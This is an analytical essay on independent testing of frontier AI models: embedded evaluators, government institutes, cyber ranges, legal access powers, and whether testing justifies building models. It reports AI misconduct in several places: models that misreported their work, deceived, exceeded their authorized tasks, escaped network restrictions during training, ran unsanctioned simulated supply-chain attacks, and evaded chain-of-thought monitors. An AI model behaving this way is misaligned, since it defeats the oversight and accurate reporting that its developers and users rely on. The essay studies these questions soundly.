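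METR acknowledged that people had to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal. That reliance matters more than usual because the evidence was ambiguous, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how it fitted together. Another evaluator with the same access could check METR's interpretation without publishing confidential information, but Anthropic has not given any other evaluator that access. The terms it announced in October for embedded evaluators allow only narrow redactions. The November report came from an older arrangement, so it cannot show how well the new terms will work.

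### OpenAI's embedded assessors

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the four organizations will have access to some of the resources that OpenAI's own researchers use, depending on what each assessment needs. These include checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with staff. OpenAI presented the agreements as part of its commitments under the White House Accord.

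METR will examine misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far and look for failures that the company's tests and monitors may have missed. METR can choose its own priorities within that run, sample from checkpoints, and read records of what the model did in training. Such records might have revealed the first warnings before the Hugging Face breach. The two organisations have also agreed in principle on another test of OpenAI's monitoring.

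Transluce will look for gaps in the tests OpenAI uses to judge a model's alignment. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers make them safer, though it will also publish some of its findings. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considers this close to contract work. It may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it's of limited use to members of the public who want an independent opinion of the company.

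Apollo's terms are the best documented. Six of its researchers will work at OpenAI for four months and assess whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions. They will examine four claims:

1. Training did not reward models for this kind of subversion.
2. Strong tests do not bring it out.
3. Models have not attempted it while OpenAI used them internally.
4. If a model reasoned about subversion, OpenAI could detect it.

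Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not ask it to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how redactions weaken its case. It can publish what it learns from an OpenAI employee only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something.

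The agreement also limits what Apollo sees. Its access covers only agreed claims, models and periods, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI may withhold information for security, intellectual property or technical reasons. It also selects the employees Apollo may speak to, although Apollo can suggest others. If anyone else at OpenAI approaches the assessors, they must involve the company before any substantive conversation.

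Several researchers complained that this falls well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organizations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. An employee can normally do both. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation had no standards yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

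The critics are right that this is not the access an employee has. Whether it is enough depends on what the assessors need to find out. Training records and checkpoints may be enough to judge a narrow claim about how a model behaved during one run, but they are less helpful for finding problems nobody thought to include in the agreement. An assessor trying to discover a failure like OpenAI's handling of the warning signs in May 2026 would want to read ordinary messages and talk freely to the people who had noticed something odd.

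Anthropic's terms for METR are more generous, at least as written, because they encourage employees to talk to the evaluators. Mowshowitz adds that OpenAI later took another useful step by releasing data on its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text. Outsiders can use such data to study progress without embedding a team at the company, though OpenAI still decides what to release.

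### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the beginning of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the company accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside safety organization. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face breach.

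Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR in that investigation. He says the company told him, verbally and without details, that it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post that The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces. He believes the real reason was that he had warned for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni says OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety groups and implied that he had leaked intellectual property. He denies it, and called the dismissals pretextual in a post quoted by KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

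In an open letter, the three fired researchers said they had coordinated their communication with outsiders with board members and senior executives. They also denied being the source of a press article about new OpenAI models that would be harder to monitor. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* describes an incident they disclosed themselves, in which Wang accidentally opened a sensitive email and told an executive about it. They asked OpenAI not to use their dismissal as a reason to abandon its work with outside evaluators.

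OpenAI rejects their account. It says an investigation found that they had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that there was "a significant breach of trust" beyond what they described in their letter. In its statement, which appears in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company says it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It also says it agrees with the letter on preserving the ability to monitor models and remains committed to embedding outside assessors.

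The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. Because OpenAI has not said what the further breach was, the researchers can't disprove the accusation. Their fear that OpenAI would drop METR has not come true so far, since METR was among the four assessors the company named in November.

The dispute could still make evaluation harder. Contracts can give evaluators the right to interview staff, but employees may say little if they think they could be fired for it. Even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals, its other employees do not know exactly which conversations the company considered unacceptable. OpenAI could reduce this problem by publishing clear rules on what staff may tell an evaluator. Its list of approved employees reduces the problem only for the people on it.

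### Money, staff and independence

METR now has much more money than when it first worked on GPT-4. In August 2026 it reported receiving about $71 million in new commitments over the previous six months, to pay for risk assessments, incident investigations and other projects. Brundage and colleagues estimated that a more thorough audit would cost at least $1 million, so the new money would pay for at most about 70 of them.

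Researchers are scarcer than money. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes METR as a 30-person non-profit, and Barnes has said that it is struggling to hire enough researchers. Non-profits will find it hard to compete with AI companies, which hire many of the same specialists and have much more to spend. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, about 70 times METR's new commitments, though Goodfire turned the offer down.

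METR relies on donations and does not accept payment for its risk assessments, but the companies it evaluates give it free access to their models and free computing credits to run them. METR's *Featured Research* lists 15 evaluations of models or groups of models between March 2023 and September 2026. METR carried out 12 of them in partnership with developers, and the other three involved open-weight models from DeepSeek and Qwen. A developer of closed models could make METR's work much harder by ending the partnership.

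The developers also choose their evaluators. A company might prefer a friendly one, and an evaluator might soften its criticism in the hope of being invited back. METR's record gives some reason to trust it. In May it said that Anthropic had failed to support a conclusion. Anthropic still gave it more access, and in November METR said that the company's public report had understated its acceleration. But outsiders can't see which criticisms METR decided not to make, or which evaluators the developers never invited.

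Evaluators also need to earn developers' trust, especially on security. METR disclosed two incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the other, attackers probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. The theft of a key to an unreleased model without safeguards would be far more serious, so evaluators with deeper access will have to spend more on protecting that access.

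In 2024, developers' reluctance was the main obstacle to modest kinds of access, and it still explains the redactions and the restrictions on interviews. But as companies grant more access, the number of qualified evaluators becomes a tighter limit. METR's six-person team at Anthropic is equal to a fifth of the 30 people METR was reported to employ, and METR has also agreed to work on OpenAI's models. If Google, Meta and xAI each asked for a team of the same size, METR would need another 18 people.

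## Can governments test models they did not build?

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) trains no frontier models, but it studied more than 30 frontier systems in roughly its first two years. It also has more money than most testers. The American centre's budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). That makes the British budget around $80 million a year, slightly more than the new commitments METR reported in August 2026.

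Government testers have some advantages over private ones. The UK AI Security Institute explains in an early account of its methods that designing a test around a realistic threat often requires highly sensitive information about who might cause harm and how. A government can use such information without publishing it. Government testers also have no commercial stake in the result. Even so, the institute thought the science was too young for anyone to certify a model as safe.

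### Simulated attacks on company networks

A capture-the-flag challenge usually tests one skill, but someone attacking a real company has to combine dozens of steps across many machines. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) therefore builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for a model to attack. One of them, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps, from first exploring a company's network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete them.

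In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. According to The Decoder, each attempt was limited to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text a model reads and writes, and results kept improving up to that limit. A patient attacker with more computing power might therefore do better. Ten attempts are too few to estimate the success rate precisely, and it could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

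A month later UK AISI tested a newer checkpoint of the same model. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, quotes the institute's results of six successes in ten attempts on "The Last Ones" and three in ten on a second range, "Cooling Tower", which no model had solved before. The improvement on the first range is weak evidence of progress by itself, because chance would produce a gain at least this large about one time in five if the two checkpoints were equally able. The success on the second range makes real progress more likely. Both checkpoints were called Mythos Preview, so a tester needs to know which one it has.

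OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also completed one of the institute's ranges. Digital Watch reports that UK AISI concluded the recent gains were not limited to one family of models. A government tester such as UK AISI is well placed to notice this because it can run unreleased models from several companies on the same tasks, if the companies agree. A developer can compare its new model with its rivals' released models, but it normally can't run their unreleased ones.

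The institute tested GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released it in September and found that the model sometimes carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulation. Early access therefore helped the institute study the model's propensities as well as its capabilities.

By then UK AISI was building harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber defence agency. The hardest, "Zero Energy", imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. It has stronger security than "The Last Ones", and its designers did not deliberately plant a way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (AI Security Institute, 1 December 2026) reports that both models solved it in every completed run and that the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

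Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an infrastructure fault cut its twelfth run short. If a model succeeds with probability p on each run, the chance of 12 successes in a row is p¹². Setting this equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 0.78, so with 95% confidence GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate on this simulation is above about 78%.

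A configuration error in the test, however, gave the models more initial access to the company's internal systems than the researchers intended, though no login details. The runs therefore provide little evidence of whether the models could have broken in from outside. UK AISI plans to test both starting positions, with and without the extra access, in the next version. It had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and no human defenders were trying to stop them. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh of the NCSC, who warned that the results do not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organization or evade a capable security team. He added that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

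UK AISI itself calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). It says the models carried out original security research on their own, which it had not seen before, and this suggests that they can do more than the range measured. Both warnings are reasonable, because the models had an easier start than they should have had but may not have reached the limit of their abilities once inside.

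The "Zero Energy" range took five months to design, build and secure, and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in just over five hours. A successful run with that model cost a median of $168, compared with $429 for GPT-6 Astra, so 12 runs cost about $2,000. The main expense is making tests that are hard enough. UK AISI had used "Zero Energy" only once, and it can no longer distinguish the two Astra models by success rate. The institute would have spent no less on this work if it had trained the models itself.

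### How Britain lost access to a model

UK AISI gets unreleased models under voluntary agreements, and in September 2026 one of these agreements failed to provide access. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September for approved partners only, and the institute had not tested it. This was the first time the institute had missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had made clear that "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model".

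On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British testers until American agencies had reviewed them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, citing Politico, attributes the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. In the same account, a senior US official said that the government wanted to secure American systems before the companies shared the models with partners, and that this had been its policy with every new frontier model.

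A British official confirmed the newspaper's report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The White House, OpenAI and Anthropic did not comment at first, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. SAN's *Third AI leader out in a year* reports that in June the US Commerce Department had already made Anthropic block foreign users from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then its strongest models, for national security reasons.

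The request less clearly explains what happened to Mythos 5.1. Mint writes that Anthropic appeared to have followed it, but the model came out more than three weeks before the request became public, and Bloomberg had found that Anthropic gave no explanation. The official's description of the policy also needs some qualification, since UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. American agencies may have finished with Astra early enough to leave the British time, or officials may have applied the policy less strictly than the quotation suggests.

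The American reason has some merit. If a model can find unknown flaws in widely used software, the people defending that software benefit from a head start. But the delay hurts the partner that has to wait. UK AISI's testing takes weeks, so if it can start only after a US review and the company releases the model soon afterwards, the institute will be testing a model that people are already using.

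A tester who does not get access before release can usually buy it afterward, like any customer, but Anthropic sold Mythos 5.1 only to approved partners. Developers restrict a release when they consider a model especially dangerous, so outsiders who rely on testing after release are most likely to be shut out of the models that most need testing.

Britain seems to have recovered much of its access in October. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its request, according to the Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Neither the administration nor the companies had confirmed the reversal. The Indian Express reports that Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, announced the next day that UK AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models.

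Narayan named only one model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but the American request had concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, so his announcement did not establish that the institute had received Mythos 5.1. The December results are better evidence about OpenAI. UK AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra without its cyber safeguards, which an ordinary customer cannot do, so OpenAI must have been cooperating by then. Narayan did not treat the matter as permanently settled. He said that anyone who relies on another country's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

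Private evaluators mainly worry about whether a developer will grant them access. In this case the developers may have been willing, but the obstacle was a third party that neither built the model nor wanted to stop its release. Because a company cannot promise access that its own government forbids, a better contract between UK AISI and Anthropic would not have helped much.

### The American testing centre

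By contrast, the United States has jurisdiction over most of the leading developers, but it gives its testing centre little money and, recently, little freedom to publish.

The centre's access began with agreements that the US AI Safety Institute signed with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, under President Biden. The agreements covered access to major new models before and after release, and joint research. The American and British institutes had also started to organize joint tests. The Trump administration renamed the US institute in 2025 and shifted its focus from safety towards innovation, but testing continued.

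Its leadership was less stable. In April 2026 the administration removed its new director, Collin Burns, after four days because of his ties to Anthropic, his former employer. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). In November the centre, by then called CAISSI, still had no permanent leader, and the head of its parent institute was doing the job alongside his own.

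In June officials also stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reports, from unnamed sources, that Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, was among those who gave the instruction. His office later made the request about British testers. The halt was to last while the administration carried out an executive order the president signed on 2 June. The centre continued its internal testing. White House officials also made it take down an announcement that it would work with Microsoft, Google and xAI.

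According to the same report, some officials thought the order gave a new group work the centre was already doing. OpenAI argued for preserving the centre. David Sacks, a White House adviser, was more worried that an overzealous testing process would slow deployment, whoever ran it.

By November, the centre had stopped publishing results for particular models, and Congress had been asking about this since August. ABC News wrote that month that the centre had stopped publishing its research, which is a slight overstatement, because in October it helped to produce the DualChem benchmark and the federal guidance on control incidents. The public can learn from a benchmark how someone might test a model, but not how the newest model performed when the government tested it.

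Two former officials also told the news organization that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the centre's findings could be softened or buried for political reasons. Others think that being closer to the president might bring the centre more influence and money. Both could be true, but without published results, outsiders can't check whether anyone has softened a finding.

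The executive order also called for a framework for testing whether advanced models can carry out cyberattacks. The White House finished it by the August deadline, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). Developers may choose whether to take part. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the White House decided not to release the framework publicly. Keeping individual test questions secret makes sense, but the public needs at least the general rules to know which models the government tests, what result would count as worrying and what happens after such a result.

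ABC News compares government testing of AI models with car safety testing. Federal researchers crash cars, analyse the data, publish it and set national standards. The American AI centre can run comparable tests on models that companies choose to supply, but it is not publishing the results and cannot set binding standards. Spending all of its $10 million would buy about ten of the more thorough audits that Brundage and colleagues priced at $1 million or more each.

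The American government has power over developers, though it has used this mainly to restrict who gets their models. The Commerce Department could order Anthropic to cut off foreign users, but no federal law gives CAISI a general right to test a model before release. Such testing is called voluntary, but a developer might agree to it partly to avoid worse treatment from a government that can block its exports.

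### What the law lets governments demand

The European Union (EU) has gone further than Britain or the United States. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, imposes extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A model is presumed to belong to this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines.

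The Commission's AI Office can demand documents from a developer. Article 92 of the Act also lets it evaluate the model if the documents are not enough to judge whether the developer is complying, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk. It can request access through an API or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts to run the evaluation. A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also require a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market.

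This is a legal power to test a model that someone else built, but it is poorly suited to testing before release. The Act does not require developers to get the Commission's approval first, and it generally exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. The power also depends on the European market, so the Commission probably has little basis to act if a company offers a model only to American organizations, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1.

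California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, mostly requires developers to disclose information. Large developers must publish a safety framework and, when they release a new frontier model, a report summarizing their risk assessments and the extent of third-party evaluators' involvement. They must also notify the state of serious safety incidents and regularly send it summaries of their assessments of risks from internal use. This last duty is unusual because it covers models that may never be released. But the state gets the company's own summary, and its officials have no right to run the model.

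New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, similarly requires large developers to have safety plans and to report serious incidents within 72 hours.

| Arrangement | Legal force | Can officials test the model? | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI's agreements | Voluntary | Yes, if the developer agrees and its government allows it | Often before release |
| CAISSI's agreements and the federal framework | Voluntary | Yes, if the developer agrees | Often before release |
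| EU AI Act | Binding | Yes, under the conditions in Article 92 | Mainly after release |
| California's act | Binding | No | Reports at release, after incidents and on internal use |
| New York's RAISE Act | Binding from 2027 | No | Safety plans and incident reports |

A tester without legal power can get better access than one with it. UK AISI has no right to any model, but it has tested models before release and without their safeguards. The EU has a right to access, but probably not before release. Developers may also share more with testers they trust than a law would force them to. A legal right is most useful when the developer and the tester disagree, or when somebody else objects, because the tester can insist on access instead of relying on permission.

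A government also needs more than a legal right to a model to test it well. Ordinary API access may not be enough, and the government would still need engineers like those who spent five months on "Zero Energy". A government that passed a strong law without funding a body like UK AISI would probably learn less than Britain does by asking developers for access.

The United States may get stronger federal rules, but a general power to test models is not close. In October the president's new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents, according to The Straits Times. This would tell officials about failures after they happen. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, written after the November elections, Wiblin considers whether Congress could pass an AI bill. Democrats will hold at least 250 seats in the House of Representatives and 56 in the Senate.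 A bill needs 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, so it would need four Republicans even if every Democrat supported it, which Wiblin thinks is probably possible. Overriding a presidential veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, including 11 Republican senators and up to 40 House Republicans.

Wiblin thinks narrower measures are more likely to win that much support, such as protection for whistleblowers, mandatory incident reports to Congress and better security for model weights. He says the Chinese government may be stealing weights from American companies, which would give it more extensive access to frontier models than the American government has. He gives no evidence that this has happened, but the comparison is fair in one respect, because a thief with the weights could run any test at any time, while CAISI has to ask companies for access.

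An international agreement could in principle protect access to AI models for countries like Britain. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has called for a single set of global principles and standards, and has promised to put AI at the top of the agenda when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. President Trump has dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme". Unless he changes his mind, British access to American models will continue to depend on separate decisions in Washington.

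### Would a national model help?

A government that cannot compel access could try to build its own frontier model. The main worry behind this idea is the one Narayan raised about relying on someone else's technology. Nobody abroad could withhold a national model from the state's testers, who could examine its weights, read its training records and test as many checkpoints as they liked.

Testers who studied a British model would still be examining the wrong one. "Zero Energy" shows how badly one model can represent another. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run, even though the same company built both. A British model from a different company, with different data and training methods, would presumably be a worse guide to Astra than Sol was. It would be an even worse guide to propensity, which varies widely even among models of similar strength.

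The UK AI Security Institute has looked at a cheaper way to learn about the frontier, which is to study open-weight models. Its internal evaluations in 2025 found that open-weight models trailed the best closed models by six to ten months, and by early 2026 the gap had narrowed. But the institute warns that these findings cannot be used to predict whether future open-weight models will match the more recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. A national model that lagged behind the frontier would have the same limitation. It would also cost a great deal to train, while open-weight models are free to download.

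A national model that reached the frontier would be more informative. If a British team found that a certain amount of computation produced a model able to break into well-defended networks, ministers would know that foreign developers might already have one, and could warn hospitals and banks to improve their defences. But this would be an uncertain forecast about foreign models, and it could not show that any particular one was safe.

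UK AISI has already given ministers this kind of warning by testing American models, on a budget far too small to train one. If Britain took money and specialists from the institute to build a national model, it would be worse at testing whichever foreign models it could still access. It would also have another dangerous model to guard.

A better argument for building a strong national model is that a country might be able to offer access to it in return for access to foreign ones, and its government would be less afraid of being cut off. Staff who had trained a frontier model might also become better at spotting gaps in another developer's records. These benefits are plausible, but the exchange depends on the other country wanting it. The United States already has several of the world's strongest models, so it might not want access to another one enough to give up its right to decide who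 sees its own.

A state may have economic or military reasons to build a frontier model, but those have to be argued separately. If the purpose is to find out how dangerous American models are, the money would be better spent on harder tests and on negotiating lasting access. In the weeks when UK AISI could not test Mythos 5.1, it could not have found out how dangerous that model was by testing a British one.

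## Does the need to test justify building frontier models?

A government that trained its own model to learn about foreign ones would be testing the wrong model, but a company that builds a frontier model tests the one it plans to use or sell.

The third step of the argument from testing is that only the builder has secure access to a model. The fourth is that safety-focused organizations should therefore build frontier models. Since outsiders can test a model with the builder's permission, the fourth step depends on whether access that doesn't require permission is worth more than the danger that another frontier model adds.

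### What a builder can do

Other companies can't take away a builder's access to its own model. When Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1, UK AISI lacked access and could do little about it, while Anthropic's own testers had access. Governments can still interfere with a builder. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that Florida's attorney general asked a state court to stop OpenAI from training new models without independent oversight. But that order would still let OpenAI test the models it already had.

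A builder can also test throughout training. OpenAI runs an alignment evaluation that can block a model from internal use, and an outsider could run such a test only if OpenAI handed over a model its own staff could not yet use. Some warning signs appear only during training. On 20 September 2026, an agent that OpenAI was training got around its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot, although it was supposed to work offline. A monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. An embedded evaluator might have seen the same alarm but would have had to ask OpenAI to stop the run.

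The builder can then fix the problems it finds. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful cyber requests more reliably and to respect safety restrictions. It also added monitoring that can stop actions that may be unauthorized. METR can show a company how an agent might get past the company's monitors, but it can't retrain the agent.

Some fixes require work from much of the company. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by the Anthropic employee who led the 2026 revision of the company's safety policy, describes what it took to protect Claude against jailbreaks that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Staff had to build filters into the products, keep them fast and cheap, deal with customers whose harmless requests the filters blocked, and make sure that partners selling the model ran the same filters. The employee is unsure whether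 the protection was worth all the effort, but no outside tester could have done this work.

Finally, a builder can decide not to release a model.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in October 2026, but shelved the release in late September because of the results of its own tests. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done. The model also went beyond its authorized tasks without checking back.

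The model had improved in that it gave up less often when a task became difficult. Mint reports that OpenAI had to choose between making the model more persistent and preventing it from taking unsafe or unauthorized actions. Saachi Jain, who leads safety systems at OpenAI, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorization and telling users what it had done.

This supports the case for building frontier models. Testing the previous Astra could not have revealed these faults, because the new model behaved worse. OpenAI tested the new model, disliked the results and cancelled its planned launch.

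But OpenAI's loss from the decision was limited. It already had GPT-6 Astra on the market, and Engadget reports that it kept GPT-6.1's base model for later versions. It planned to find the cause of the faults and train the correct behaviour with reinforcement learning. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, about seven weeks after the cancellation. OpenAI therefore accepted a delay, which is weak evidence that it would withhold a model if that meant losing its position to a competitor.

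The replacement had some similar faults. According to OpenAI's safety summary, quoted by Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work and was better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a separate section on "blocker deception". OpenAI may have had good reasons to think that these faults were milder than GPT-6.1's or that its safeguards could contain them. But the press reports on GPT-6.1 give no scores, so their readers can't tell whether GPT-6.2 met a standard that GPT-6.1 had failed or OpenAI lowered the standard.

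Withholding a model also requires authority over its release, which a company has because it owns the model. A regulator with the same test results and the power to block a release could have made the same decision without training a model.

### The circularity objection

The objection to the fourth step is that testing can bring the danger a new model adds down towards zero, but not below it, so a developer can't justify building the model by pointing to the danger that its tests will remove. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1, for example, it protected the public from a model it had made itself. Similarly, a carmaker has to crash-test its new car, but the chance to crash-test its own cars isn't a reason to found a car company.

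In a 2023 online discussion of Anthropic's case for frontier research, one of the company's employees considered the possibility that making advanced AI safe is close to impossible. The employee wrote that "no potentially catastrophic system should be created without very compelling evidence" that this is not the case. Testing a finished system can't meet that standard, because testing provides the evidence only after the system exists.

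The objection is only that a company can't count removing a danger as a benefit if it introduced the danger itself. It doesn't apply to other reasons a company might have for building a model, such as speeding up medical research or making money, and it doesn't imply that testing an existing model is pointless. But anyone who defends building on safety grounds has to identify a benefit outside the company's own model.

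### Does safety research need more capable models?

One possible justification is that building frontier models may teach developers how to make AI safer. In 2023 Sam Altman called it a false dichotomy to discuss safety and capabilities separately, and said that OpenAI's best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of the AI companies, argued the same year that capabilities were advancing far faster than anyone's ability to make AI safe.

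Anthropic employees gave a more detailed defence in the 2023 discussion. According to the employee quoted above, staff collectively treated easy, intermediate and nearly hopeless versions of the safety problem as about equally likely, because they had little evidence about which was correct. The company put more of its effort into the easier versions, where it thought research could, for example, raise the chance of a good outcome from 20% to 30%. In case the problem was nearly hopeless, the company aimed first to recognize this, using interpretability and tests for dangerous failures.

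A critic in the same discussion accepted that researchers need experiments but drew the opposite conclusion. If nobody can predict when an ability will appear in a larger model, the critic argued, a careful company should stop scaling and work out what changed between GPT-3 and GPT-4. The company could start by trying to predict harmless new abilities, and build the next model after showing that it understood the current ones.

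Both sides want experiments, so they disagree mainly about which models to run them on. The critic is right that existing models offer plenty to study. Most published safety results didn't require a frontier model, although stronger models often made the work more realistic. Anthropic is also right that new models sometimes do things earlier ones didn't. For example, few people would have predicted that about 1,200 agents would trade messages on an unauthorized channel during a test.

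But knowing how a certain kind of model misbehaves protects people only if somebody is going to build models of that kind. So the case for learning from frontier models again depends on what other developers will do.

### Would others build the models anyway?

If rivals are going to build equally capable models, a cautious developer that stays out prevents little. When METR introduced the idea of a responsible scaling policy in 2023, it warned that cautious developers might slow down while incautious ones moved ahead as fast as they could. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quotes this warning. Its lead author, who had worked with METR on the idea, takes a firmer position, writing that it was never part of the plan "to get responsible actors to unilaterally slow down when others won't". The author doesn't see the race to powerful AI as mainly a coordination problem and doubts that a pause by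 Anthropic would cause others to follow.

This is plausible as a prediction. Several companies now have models near the frontier, so losing one wouldn't remove a capability from the world for long. But it may delay the capability, which gives testers and defenders more time.

A new developer also changes what the others do. In the 2023 discussion, one participant gave Anthropic credit for not releasing Claude before OpenAI released ChatGPT, even though an earlier release could have brought it money and attention. Another suggested that OpenAI had developed ChatGPT partly because someone there had seen or heard about a demonstration of Claude, but was only about 30% confident of this. Another point from the discussion was that a company speeds up the race least if it builds nothing, somewhat more if it builds a model in complete secrecy, more again if competitors learn of the model, and most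 if it publicizes and sells it. A company that pays for its research by selling models can't keep them secret.

The rivalry continued in November 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra days before Anthropic's planned stock-market debut. OpenAI claimed that the model had beaten Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a benchmark of professional work at a fraction of the cost, Bloomberg reports.

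Every developer can also use the excuse that others would build frontier models anyway. If three companies each build for this reason, each may be right about the other two, but together they create the situation they all call inevitable.

Even if the prediction is correct, it shows only that building a model adds little to a danger that was coming anyway, not that it reduces the danger. To justify building the model, the builder has to make other companies' models safer.

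### Do methods and findings carry over?

A builder could do this by sharing what it learns. Anthropic (2026) says in its announcement of the revised policy that some companies have adopted filters like its own against biological weapons. After OpenAI disclosed its models' part in the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic searched its own records and found three incidents. In both cases, one developer's experience led others to improve their precautions.

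Testing methods seem to carry over from one model to another better than findings do. A filter design or a way of searching test records can work on many models, but Anthropic's finding that one Claude model behaves well is weak evidence about the next Astra. This is a problem for the argument that testing justifies building frontier models, which starts from the claim that danger is specific to each model. If findings about one model were good enough to protect the users of another, testers could also learn about the newest model from those already available, and would have less need for a frontier model of their own. If findings don't carry over well, building a model does less to make other developers' models safer.

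The defender can reply, probably correctly, that methods carry over even though verdicts don't. But people outside the developers also create many of those methods. Scale and CAISSI produced DualChem, and UK AISI built "Zero Energy", without training a frontier model. Safeguards support the defender's case better than tests do, because a company that runs filters for millions of customers learns things that an outside laboratory might not.

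Developers also have commercial reasons to keep their findings to themselves, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's November report showed.

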